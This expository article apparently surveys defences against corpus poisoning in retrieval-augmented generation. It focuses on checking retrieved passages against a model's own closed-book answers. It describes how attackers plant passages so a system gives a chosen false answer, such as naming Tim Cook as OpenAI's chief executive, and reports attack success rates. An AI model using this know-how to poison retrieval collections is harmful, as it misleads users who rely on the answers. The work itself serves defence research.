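# Using a language model's own knowledge to detect conflicts between retrieved documents

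## Retrieved documents, planted documents and what the model already knows

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity work this way. Retrieval gives the model access to material newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also lets anyone who can add text to the searched collection influence the answers.

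One defence against false text in the collection relies on what the model learned in training. The system gets the model's answer without documents, compares it with the retrieved passages, and gives less weight to passages that disagree. This seems obviously right for a famous fact, but much less so for a fact that changed last month or appears only in a company's internal files.

### From question to answer

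Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system had the parts that most RAG systems still have. A retriever converts the user's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores it against a stored vector for every passage in the collection. Their collection was Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The k passages with the highest scores (the "top-k") go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues trained the system with k set to 5 or 10.

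In one version of their system the generator read each passage separately. The probability of an answer y to a question x was then a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight the retriever assigns to the passage. The second is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given that passage. Today a plain RAG system usually puts all k passages into a single prompt instead of computing this sum, which makes it harder to tell how much each passage contributed. The formula is still useful for describing defences that down-weight a passage. They shrink its term in the sum by deleting the passage, ranking its claim lower or weakening its effect on word probabilities.

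### What the weights hold

A language model learns many facts during training and stores them in its weights. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) uses the standard term for these facts, parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short. Lewis and colleagues found evidence of memory in their system's results on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, whereas a system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero.

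They also measured how far documents can override the model's memory. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from the Wikipedia of each date, and asked the same model, without retraining it, who held each position. With the 2016 index the model got 70% of the 2016 leaders right, and with the 2018 index it got 68% of the 2018 leaders right. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. They presented this as an advantage, since replacing the index is enough to update the system. It is also a little alarming, because an attacker who can alter the index could change the model's answers.

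A model's memory can disagree with a retrieved document for ordinary reasons. The model's weights stop changing when training ends, so its knowledge becomes outdated, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, identifies updated information as a common cause of conflict. The model may also have learned something false, or the document may be false. Most of the difficulty with the defence arises because the disagreement alone does not show which of these has happened.

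*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* sorts conflicts into three kinds:

- Document against document. Two retrieved passages give different answers. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and crafted misinformation as sources of this.
- Document against memory. A passage contradicts what the model would answer without it. This is the conflict that the defence looks for.
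- Memory against itself. The same model gives different answers when someone rewords the question, mainly, according to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), because its training data contained conflicting information.

The defence compares passages with the internal answer, which is the answer or short passage that the model produces from memory alone. Conflict inside memory can make this comparison unreliable. If a small change in wording changes the internal answer from one name to another, the verdict on every passage can change too.

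### Corpus poisoning

In February 2024, Zou, Geng and colleagues studied, in *PoisonedRAG*, an attacker who plants documents so that a system gives a chosen false answer whenever a user asks a particular question. The attacker doesn't alter the model and only adds text to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages or hosting websites that the system will index. This is called corpus poisoning, and the planted texts are called injected passages.

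Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each targeted question in collections of millions of texts, and the retriever returned five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one document) and 91% from MS-MARCO (questions put to the Bing search engine). When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the rate was at least 88% for all eight models they tested.

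Zou and colleagues measured these figures with five injected passages and five retrieved ones, so the model had almost no genuine text to read. When they retrieved more than five passages, the prompt included more genuine ones and the success rate dropped. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later re-ran the attack and measured a success rate of 62% on Natural Questions. The rate was 11% in a version of the collection with many more texts containing the correct answer, partly because the retriever returned fewer of the injected passages. So the attack is strongest where the collection holds little about the question.

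Zhang and colleagues report two measures that are common in this literature. Accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which it gives the attacker's false answer. The two need not add up to 100%, since a system can also refuse to answer or give a different wrong answer. A system that refused every question would be useless despite a perfect ASR of zero, so ASR means little without accuracy.

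In the 62% result, accuracy was 27% even though nearly all the retrieved passages were injected. The model probably drew many of its correct answers from memory.

The poison rate is the share of retrieved passages that are injected. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead counts injected passages before retrieval. If the retriever is set to return five passages, injecting four makes the rate 80%, whether or not all four are retrieved.

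### Counting passages

Zou and colleagues illustrate their attack with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and later papers have kept the example. The right answer is Sam Altman. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) names him as chief executive in December 2026. The attacker wants the model to answer Tim Cook, who is best known for running Apple. Suppose the retriever returns five passages and at least one names Cook.

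The natural first defence is to choose the answer that most passages support. If one passage names Cook and four name Altman, the system answers Altman. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a system named RobustRAG. It splits the passages into separate groups (by default one passage each), has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A single injected passage can then spoil only one of these answers, whereas in a shared prompt it can spoil the whole response.

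For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a plain majority vote, and Xiang and colleagues can prove when the vote is safe. If an attacker controls k′ of the k retrieved passages, the votes from the other k − k′ stay the same whatever the attacker writes. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. So if the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ among the votes the attacker doesn't control, no injected text can change the result.

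If two of the five passages about OpenAI are injected, the three honest ones give Altman a three-vote lead, which the two injected votes for Cook can't overcome. If three are injected, the two honest passages give Altman a lead of only two, and Cook wins 3–2. Voting protects the correct answer until injected passages outnumber honest ones, after which it selects the attacker's answer.

In practice, a majority vote can fail before half the passages are poisoned, because some honest passages don't help answer the question. Suppose that two planted passages name Cook, two honest ones name Altman, and the fifth is an honest page about OpenAI's office lease. The vote is tied at a poison rate of only 40%. Xiang and colleagues likewise require the passages that contain useful information to outnumber the injected ones. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents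 do not directly contain the true answer, so a small number of planted passages could outvote those that do.

Free-text answers are harder to compare, since "Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" are different strings. RobustRAG counts keywords across the separate answers and keeps the frequent ones. With one injected passage among ten, this cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 80% to 15% on a set of news questions, using the small open model Mistral-7B. The proven guarantees were more modest, covering about 70% of multiple-choice questions and between 26% and 38% of short free-text ones. With five of ten passages corrupted, the guarantees covered no questions.

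Zhou and colleagues ran RobustRAG's keyword version at higher poison rates, on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model:

| Poison rate | No defence: accuracy | No defence: ASR | RobustRAG: accuracy | RobustRAG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | – | 61% | – |
| 20% | 26% | 73% | 51% | 27% |
| 40% | 4% | 93% | 37% | 46% |
| 60% | 3% | 97% | 23% | 63% |
| 80% | 2% | 98% | 15% | 75% |
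| 100% | 2% | 98% | 11% | 83% |

Counting clearly helps when few passages are injected. But its protection weakens from the first injected passage onwards, rather than holding until half the passages are injected and then collapsing, as simple arithmetic would suggest. This is what one would expect if many genuine passages don't address the question.

Leaving out the explicit vote does not avoid the problem either. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) found that retrieval-augmented models already favour evidence that appears more often, as well as evidence that matches their memory. The second tendency seems to be a rough, undesigned version of the memory check, but the table suggests that it is far too weak to rely on.

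### What memory could add

Xiang and colleagues mostly set aside the model's own knowledge. They argued in a footnote that this knowledge is either unavailable or unreliable, since otherwise nobody would need retrieval. They did use it in a variant of RobustRAG for longer texts, which builds the answer word by word. When the passages give no clear winner for the next word, this variant takes the word the model would have produced without any passages. An attacker who controls only the passages cannot corrupt that word. They switched the feature off for short answers, saying it became less helpful there.

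The footnote was reasonable for the models they tested. Llama-2-7B's closed-book accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly without documents, was 10% on their Natural Questions sample. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B reached 70% on the same benchmark without documents, and GPT-4o reached 76%. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 71% with clean documents but only 26% with a single injected passage per question, far lower than without any documents.

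That result overstates how reliable the model's memory is in general, because Natural Questions consists of old public questions that training data covers well. On HotpotQA, the same model scored 38% from memory and 71% with clean documents, so discarding the documents would have lowered its score by 33 points. A designer therefore wants to keep the documents and use memory to pick out the bad ones. Astute RAG, a method from 2024, does this by sorting passages and the model's own answers into groups that agree. TrustRAG combines a memory check with a filter for suspiciously similar passages.

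If the model's memory counts as one more vote, three passages for Cook and two for Altman become a 3–3 tie, and with four injected passages Cook still wins 4–2. To help where voting fails, memory has to be able to outweigh several passages at once, and all of them when the poison rate is 100%. But suppose OpenAI appoints a new chief executive after the model's training ends. Five accurate passages then name the new person while memory gives Altman, which is the same pattern of agreement and disagreement that five injected passages would produce. Without other information, a check strong enough to reject the five false passages will also reject the five true ones.

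### Six premises

The case for the check therefore rests on six premises. The experiments below test them in this order.

1. The model holds a correct answer. For the head of OpenAI it very likely does. For the contents of a private contract it has had no chance to learn one.
2. The system can draw that answer out uninfluenced by the documents. If the passages affect the internal answer, the comparison is between the passages and an echo of themselves.
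3. The comparison finds the disagreement. It has to treat "Altman" and "Sam Altman" as the same answer and "Altman" and "Cook" as different ones, and do the equivalent for claims much longer than a name.
4. The conflict-resolution step, or resolver, gives the weight to the better source. This is the stage that decides which source the final answer should follow, and finding a conflict is no use if the resolver then sides with Cook.
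5. Disagreement usually comes from a false passage and not from a stale or mistaken memory. Where this fails, the system rejects true passages, which are its false alarms. A mistaken memory may not look doubtful, either: *Task Matters* (2025) cites a finding that stronger models show more confidence in their own incorrect knowledge than in the external text.
6. Injected passages do disagree with memory. A false passage about something the model never learned contradicts nothing, and neither does one that repeats an error the model already makes. The comparison accepts both, and they become missed injections.

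## Getting the model's own answer before it reads the documents

A model's ability to answer correctly from its own knowledge depends mainly on the question, but the system's design determines whether the documents distort that answer. The experiments show fairly clearly that it is better to ask the model in a separate call, with no documents in the prompt.

### What models know without documents

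Mallen and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models are much more reliable about popular subjects than obscure ones. Their benchmark, PopQA, consists of short factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. It measures how well known a subject is by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 of these questions, with equal numbers from the low, middle and high page-view ranges. Closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek V3 to 62% for GPT-5.5. The scoring could miss short surnames, so the true figures may be a little higher. Even so, GPT-5.5 failed to answer more than a third of the questions correctly, and on those a memory check has no correct answer to compare with the documents.

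How a model responds when it lacks an answer matters as much as how often it has one. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall (how much of the reference information a model produced) separately from precision (how much of what it produced was right) on 600 entities from the database Wikidata. GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for the least popular entities and 39% for the most popular, while its precision was nearly the same, at 76% and 79%. So on obscure subjects it mostly produced less information, and only a slightly larger share of it was wrong. That suits a memory check, because a model that gives no answer doesn't reject any documents. DeepSeek V3.2 is a worse candidate because about half of what it produced on the least popular entities was wrong.

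An event's date affects closed-book accuracy even more than popularity does. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events and allowed them to decline to answer. Accuracy ranged from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 78% for GPT-5.1 on events between January 2020 and April 2024, which the models' training data covered, but only from 1.3% to 10% on events after training ended.

Some apparent memory failures are faults in the benchmark. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) examined 1,000 items from Natural Questions and found 240 whose reference answers were outdated or didn't match the question. Correcting the answers raised the score of one large model, Qwen3-235B, from 71% to 76%.

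### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to send the question alone and ask for a short reply. This takes one extra call, and a short reply is easy to compare with a name in a passage. But a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested a model on facts it had learned as plain statements. The model produced the fact 99.7% of the time when the request was a statement to complete, but never when the request took the form of a list. Copying one internal state from the statement request into the list request raised the score from 0% to 96%, so the facts were already in the weights. This is an extreme case, but it means that one failed closed-book reply is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

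A longer format may bring out more of what the model knows. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes GenRead as a method in which the model writes a background document about the question and then answers from that document. In recitation, the model similarly starts by writing out what it remembers of a relevant passage. Astute RAG and TrustRAG also have the model write a passage. A passage contains dates, roles and related names as well as the answer, which gives the system more to compare with the retrieved documents, but it also gives the model more room to invent details.

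CARE-RAG, the system in *Rethinking All Evidence*, collects several answers. Write M for the model, q for the question, Π for an instruction and E_p for the list of answers so far. Then:

a₀ = M(q; Π_init)

aᵢ = M(q, E_p; Π_iter), for i = 1, …, n − 1

E_p = {a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁}

The model first answers given only the question. Each later prompt includes its earlier answers and an instruction to give a different view. None of these prompts contain retrieved documents, so the answers don't depend on retrieval, although later answers do depend on earlier ones. The system then merges the answers and compares the result with a condensed version of the retrieved documents.

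The method suits a model whose memory contains conflicting answers, since a single reply would include only one of them. In tests with ordinary retrieval and no injected passages, removing this stage lowered exact-match accuracy by a modest 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points across two small models and three benchmarks.

Whatever the format, the model needs the option to say that it doesn't know. Otherwise it has to guess, and the system may reject a true passage for disagreeing with the guess. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual memory, allows for such replies. Graders mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the final score balances answering everything against answering only when confident (*Thomson*, 2026).

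Letting a model decline a question doesn't by itself stop it from guessing. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, allowed models to decline questions built from Wikidata. Without documents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 43% of the questions correctly and 45% incorrectly, and declined the other 12%. A system that treated every answer as knowledge would compare the documents with a wrong answer about half the time.

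### Why the order matters

If the documents are already in the prompt, they can influence the model's answer even when it is told to answer from memory, and the model may only repeat what it has just read.

Pham Van and Tran measured this by keeping each question fixed and changing only the facts supplied with it. For questions the models answered correctly without documents, they supplied a false version of the relevant fact and left the models free to use their own knowledge. Qwen3.5 then answered correctly only 8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 12%. Llama repeated the false fact in 20% of cases and declined to answer in 68%, so documents can stop a model from giving a correct answer it knows even when it doesn't repeat the false one.

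Documents can keep a model from using its own knowledge even when they aren't false. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) examined 200 questions that Llama 3.1 70B could answer alone but failed once it received complementary information. In 93.5% of these cases, the model relied only on the supplied text, although the instructions asked it to use its own knowledge.

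Results conflict on whether a firmer instruction can fix this. *Task Matters* selected facts on which a model gave the same answer under several wordings of the prompt, then asked multiple-choice questions about them, showing the model a passage but instructing it to rely on memory alone. GPT-5.2 scored 89% when the passage supported its memory, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% when the contradiction was plausible. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 resisted much better, following a false document only 6% of the time under a similar instruction.

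The two studies used different documents as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata used a single blunt sentence and warned that the document might contain errors. *Task Matters* took its plausible passages from existing datasets of real conflicts. An attacker will presumably write something plausible, so the 34% figure is the more relevant warning.

Jeripity Venkata also tested a design in which the model first answers in a clean call, then receives the contradicting sentence in the next turn of the same conversation. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

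| Model | Correct without documents | Follows false sentence | Follows it after answering first | Follows it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | 53% | 71% |

Answering first helps most of these models only a little. The gain is larger on well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 95% of the time on the least popular third of subjects and 71% of the time on the most popular third. The system therefore needs to get the model's answer before it reads the documents, and also to preserve that answer afterwards, because a model that is free to revise its answer after reading usually will.

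How the earlier answer is presented to the model matters. When Jeripity Venkata merely reminded GPT-5.5 of its previous answer in the same message as the false sentence, the model followed the false sentence 98% of the time, the same as with no reminder.

As a shortcut, Lai and Huang put the passage in the prompt, asked the model to answer from its own knowledge first, and told it to keep that answer if the passage contradicted it. OpenAI's o4-mini still adopted the passage's false answer 84% of the time, compared with 82% under an ordinary prompt. This is a weak test because the questions concerned events after the model's training, so it had few correct answers to keep.

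In another of their results, GPT-5.1 switched from correct to false answers on 552 questions under a prompt that gave the passage priority. Under a prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave the model's knowledge priority, it answered 546 of those questions correctly, so it could still recall the answers after reading the passage. But because this depends so much on the instructions, leaving the documents out is a more reliable way to get the model's own answer.

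Pham Van and Tran's system is a partial exception to the rule. Before answering, the model reads the retrieved facts and writes short notes that confirm, contradict or add to them. On questions where false facts had cut accuracy to 8% for Qwen and 12% for Llama, the full system raised it to 67% and 32%. The notes also brought out knowledge that a short reply had missed. On 38% of the questions a model got wrong without documents, it still stated the key fact correctly in a note, though some of that may come from hints in the retrieved facts. The system also checks each note by showing it to the model on its own, without the retrieved facts, and asking whether it is true.

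### When the model prefers its own text

Once the model has written a background passage without seeing any documents, the system has to compare that passage with the retrieved documents. Tan and colleagues found heavy bias in the obvious method, which is to put both in a prompt and let the model decide.

In one study, researchers took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and paired each with two passages of similar length, one written by a model and one retrieved from Wikipedia. They kept only cases where the two passages led to different answers and exactly one was right, and they randomised the order of the passages. When GPT-4's own passage led to the right answer, it answered 91% of the Natural Questions cases correctly. When the retrieved passage did, GPT-4 answered only 18% correctly, although it had answered all of those questions correctly when given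 the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also favoured the generated passages.

GPT-3.5 prefers the generated passage even when that passage disagrees with the model's memory. Tan and colleagues selected questions where the generated passage, the retrieved passage and the model's short closed-book reply all gave different answers. GPT-3.5 chose the generated passage's answer 68% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 13% of the time, and its own closed-book answer less than 1% of the time. Agreement with memory therefore doesn't explain the preference in these cases, and the result is evidence that text in the prompt can almost completely displace memory.

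Tan and colleagues found two better explanations for the models' preference for generated passages. Generated passages resemble the question more closely, often repeating its phrasing, and the preference was stronger when the difference in similarity was larger. Generated passages are also complete, while retrieved ones are chunks cut from articles. To test the effect of completeness, the researchers had models write longer passages and cut them at the end of a sentence to match the retrieved ones. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always follows the generated text, cutting the passages lowered GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions from 0.75 to 0.49 and Llama-2-13B's from 0.61 to 0.26.

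In a memory check, a false passage the model writes from memory can beat a true retrieved one because it reads better. The preference also extends to text by other models. GPT-3.5 followed wrong passages by Llama-2-13B 67% of the time, so an attacker who uses a language model to write injected passages could gain the same advantage. Newer models may be less biased than these 2023 models, but a designer still has good reason to reduce both sources to short claims before comparing them, so that style and completeness count for less.

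### How confident is the internal answer?

A model's answer about Sam Altman should be able to outweigh more conflicting documents when the model is nearly certain than when it is guessing. Designers can estimate this confidence in four main ways.

**Token probability.** A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

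p(y | q) = Π p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When an answer's score is the product of its token probabilities, longer answers score lower because more probabilities are multiplied together. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Altman" and "Sam Altman", also split its probability between them. Pham Van and Tran avoid both problems by asking the model whether a single note is true and computing P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) from the first token of the reply.

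**Agreement across samples.** The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and calculates the share of responses that give the most common answer. Suppose five closed-book calls about OpenAI's chief executive give Altman four times and Mira Murati, who held the post briefly in 2023, once. Agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

**Semantic entropy.** This measures how spread out the samples are after the system has grouped answers with the same meaning. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, then

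H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For the 4–1 split, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50. Five matching answers would give 0, and five different ones would give ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If two of the four matching answers were "Altman" and two were "Sam Altman", counting them as different answers instead of grouping them would raise H to 1.05 and make the model look far less certain than it is.

**Stated confidence.** The system prompts the model to rate its confidence in its answer as a number. This takes little compute and works with any model, but the number is only more generated text.

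None of these numbers is useful until someone has checked it against actual accuracy. A confidence measure is calibrated if answers with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Take 100 questions that each split 4–1. If the majority answer is right on 80 of them, agreement is calibrated at that level. If it is right on only 60, the measure is overconfident by 0.2. Expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups b of answers with similar confidence, weighting each group by its size:

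ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Five samples are also too few to estimate reliably how often the model gives an answer. A model that names Altman only 60% of the time will still name him in at least four of five samples about a third of the time. More samples would improve the estimate. More seriously, the model may have a high probability of giving a false answer, and more samples wouldn't reveal the error because they all come from the same model.

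*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured where the right answer ranked among the possible next tokens when small models gave confident wrong answers. On TriviaQA the median rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, it was 16 for Qwen-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B, and for Mistral the right answer was missing from the top 100 in about 35% of cases. Repeated sampling would rarely find an answer ranked that low and would mostly return the same mistake.

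The model's own answers can also mislead on popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted LLaMA-3-8B's answers by the model's internal signals. On the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct and 14% were errors whose signals resembled those of correct recall. On the least popular, the figures were 5% and 1%. Errors that looked like knowledge were therefore more common on popular subjects, where a designer would be most inclined to trust the model.

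CARE-RAG's repeated answers can't serve as a confidence measure, because the model is told to give a different view each time and the answers are meant to disagree. Pham Van and Tran's repetition is better suited to the purpose. They have the model write its notes six times under the same instruction and count how many runs produce each note. Dropping the five randomised runs lowered their system's score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) by between three and four points.

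A model's calibration depends heavily on the questions. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.046 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, but 0.386 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With verbalised confidence, the errors were larger, at 0.113 and 0.499.

Training a separate component to estimate confidence can help, but the benefit may not carry over to new material. Pham Van and Tran's trained selector, which scores candidate answers from both memory and documents, had a calibration error of only 0.054 with Llama on the kind of questions it was trained on. On a different benchmark, it assigned an average confidence of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. A designer who sets a confidence threshold using public trivia questions therefore has to retest it on the questions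 the system's users ask.

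## What counts as a conflict and how it is detected

Once a system has the model's own answer, it must identify which passages disagree with it. This is mostly easy when the answer is a name, such as Altman. It is hard when two texts only appear to contradict each other, or when a single word creates a contradiction between two almost identical texts.

### Answers that cannot both be right

Two answers conflict if they cannot both be correct for the same question, read the same way and asked at the same date. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, use a similar test, in which answers are compatible if one person could reasonably agree with all of them. Many differences between texts are not conflicts by this standard.

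- Irrelevance. For the question of when the Titanic set sail, one page in their benchmark gives 10 April 1912, and another mentions that the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland on 11 April. The second page doesn't answer the question, but a program that only extracts dates would find a contradiction.
- Difference in detail. "April 1912" is compatible with "10 April 1912". It is also compatible with "11 April 1912", although the two exact dates conflict with each other. A system therefore can't safely group answers by chaining together pairs that agree.
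- Aliases. One passage names Robert Galbraith as the author of *The Cuckoo's Calling* and another names J. K. Rowling. The names have no word in common, but Galbraith is Rowling's pen name.
- Ambiguous names. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth. It is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor.
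- Several right answers. In police use, "CI" can mean confidential informant or circle inspector.

The date is often the hardest part of the definition to apply, because passages leave it out. The model's memory usually has no date either. For the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, Cattan and colleagues found pages giving 35, 37 and 38, each of which may have been right at the time. They classify this as a conflict caused by outdated information, and it disappears once every figure has a date.

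Splitting pages into passages can also create apparent conflicts. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", the short extracts in the search results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car.

Cattan and colleagues' benchmark contains 458 queries with about nine search results each. Two annotators labelled each query independently and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. The answers were incompatible for 182 queries, of which 115 involved differing opinions or research findings, 62 involved outdated information, and only 5 involved misinformation. These proportions don't apply to a system under attack, because the queries were chosen as likely to produce disagreement and nobody had planted passages. They do suggest that in ordinary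 use, even a correctly detected conflict rarely comes from misinformation.

### Comparing two finished answers

The simplest detector compares the model's answer from memory with the RAG system's answer, without checking individual passages. *CtrlRAG* (2025) describes such a defence, called "dual parametric memory confrontation". The model first answers from memory in fewer than 50 words, and may say that it doesn't know. It then answers from the retrieved passages. A third call receives both answers and returns the answer if they match, or "None" if they don't.

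If the system stopped there and gave the user no answer, it could answer correctly only when the model's memory and the RAG system were both right, so its accuracy could not exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, which was 62% for GPT-5.5 on Jeripity Venkata's questions. Documents could only confirm answers the model already knew, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. However, the attacker's answer would reach the user only if the model's memory contained the same falsehood or the comparison failed.

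The version tested in *CtrlRAG* avoids this loss by treating "None" as a signal to retrieve more passages and compare again. After a set number of rounds it gives the latest answer from the documents, whether or not memory agrees. The default test used GPT-4o and 50 questions from MS-MARCO, with five injected passages per question. The attack success rate was 12% according to the results table and 14% according to the text, a difference of one question, and accuracy was 95.5%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five, without consulting memory, left the rate at 40%. Filtering individual passages against memory brought it down to 14% but cut accuracy to 76.7%. (The accuracy figures are probably relative to the undefended system, since three other defences scored exactly 100%.)

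Comparing finished answers helped detect conflicts, but recovery depended on finding more true passages. Wider retrieval can find fewer of these in a collection that holds little about the question. The comparison also doesn't show which passage caused the disagreement, so the system can't remove that passage.

### Comparing claims

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, compare individual facts. Their system starts by having the model write down what it knows, in three steps that don't involve the documents:

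1. The model lists the knowledge it needs to answer question Q: K_self = {k₁, …, kₙ}.
2. It writes a background passage from the question and that list: C_self = G₁(Q, K_self).
3. It breaks the passage into separate facts: F_self = {f₁, …, fₘ}.

The system then splits the retrieved text into chunks and turns each fact and chunk into a vector. It compares each fact with each chunk by cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions, and selects the closest chunks. The model answers from these chunks and judges whether the answer is reliable and the chunks are sufficient. If not, it adds relevant parts of the full retrieved text and reasons step by step to a final answer.

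However, two texts can be similar and still contradict each other. The remembered fact "Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI" is similar both to a chunk that names Altman and to one that names Cook, because both are about who runs OpenAI. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in medicine, where highly similar abstracts contradicted each other and made models' answers less accurate. FaithfulRAG's matching step therefore finds only places where a conflict could exist. The model detects the conflict itself during its final reasoning, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues did not score that detection separately.

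With Llama-3.1-8B, FaithfulRAG scored between 80% and 86% on four benchmarks, compared with 63% to 70% when the same model received the documents in an ordinary prompt. The model scored between 8% and 28% from memory alone. These scores are low because most of the questions come with documents that researchers altered to contradict the model's memory, and the benchmarks count the document's answer as correct. The system could hardly distinguish an injected passage from these altered documents, so a high score on these benchmarks is more a reason to doubt it as a defence against corpus poisoning than a reason to choose it.

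Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the list of required knowledge lowered performance by 1.1 points on average, removing the background passage lowered it by 1.9, and removing the final reasoning stage lowered it by 22. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model reason about the selected text, and rather little from the elaborate method of getting it to state what it remembers.

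Liu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *TruthfulRAG*, break the documents down into triples, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a second entity, such as (OpenAI, chief executive, Sam Altman). The model extracts triples from all the retrieved text, and the system joins them into a knowledge graph, a network in which entities are points and relations are the links between them. It finds the entities and relations closest to those in the question, follows up to two links from each of these entities, and scores each resulting path p:

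Ref(p) = α · (share of the key entities on p) + β · (share of the key relations on p)

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. For the question about OpenAI, the best paths would probably include one leading to Altman and one leading to Cook.

Each of the best paths then goes through a test for conflict with memory. The model answers once without documents and once with the path, and the system measures its uncertainty both times:

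H = −(1/|l|) Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ log₂ pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾

Here |l| is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the probability of the i-th candidate among the k likeliest tokens at position t. The conflict signal is the change in entropy:

ΔHₚ = H(with path p) − H(from memory)

The system registers a conflict when ΔHₚ exceeds a threshold τ, which Liu and colleagues set to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B and to 3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

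Suppose the answer is a single token. From memory, the model gives Altman a probability of 90% and one other name 10%, so H is 0.47 bits. Given a path that names Cook, the model might split its probability across four names at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which raises H to 1.85 bits. The increase of 1.38 exceeds the threshold of 1, so the system registers a conflict.

But if the path shifts the model's answer so that Cook gets 98% and one other name 2%, entropy falls to 0.14 bits, and the test classifies a complete reversal as agreement. This is a serious weakness, because the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment adopted a single false sentence between 85% and 99% of the time. Even if the model splits its probability evenly between Altman and Cook, entropy is only 1 bit, so the increase can't exceed a threshold of 1.

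A contradicting passage is also harder to detect when the model's memory is uncertain, because H starts high and the passage has less room to raise it. This can happen with facts that change or that people dispute, for which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) expects conflict inside memory.

TruthfulRAG also does the opposite of what the memory check requires, because it keeps the paths that raise the model's uncertainty, on the theory that they correct its misconceptions, and drops the rest. In the first example above, it would keep the path naming Cook and drop any path that confirmed Altman. A designer could use the same signal to remove contradicting paths, but Liu and colleagues tested only the version that favours documents. Other methods use changes in entropy to adjust word probabilities directly.

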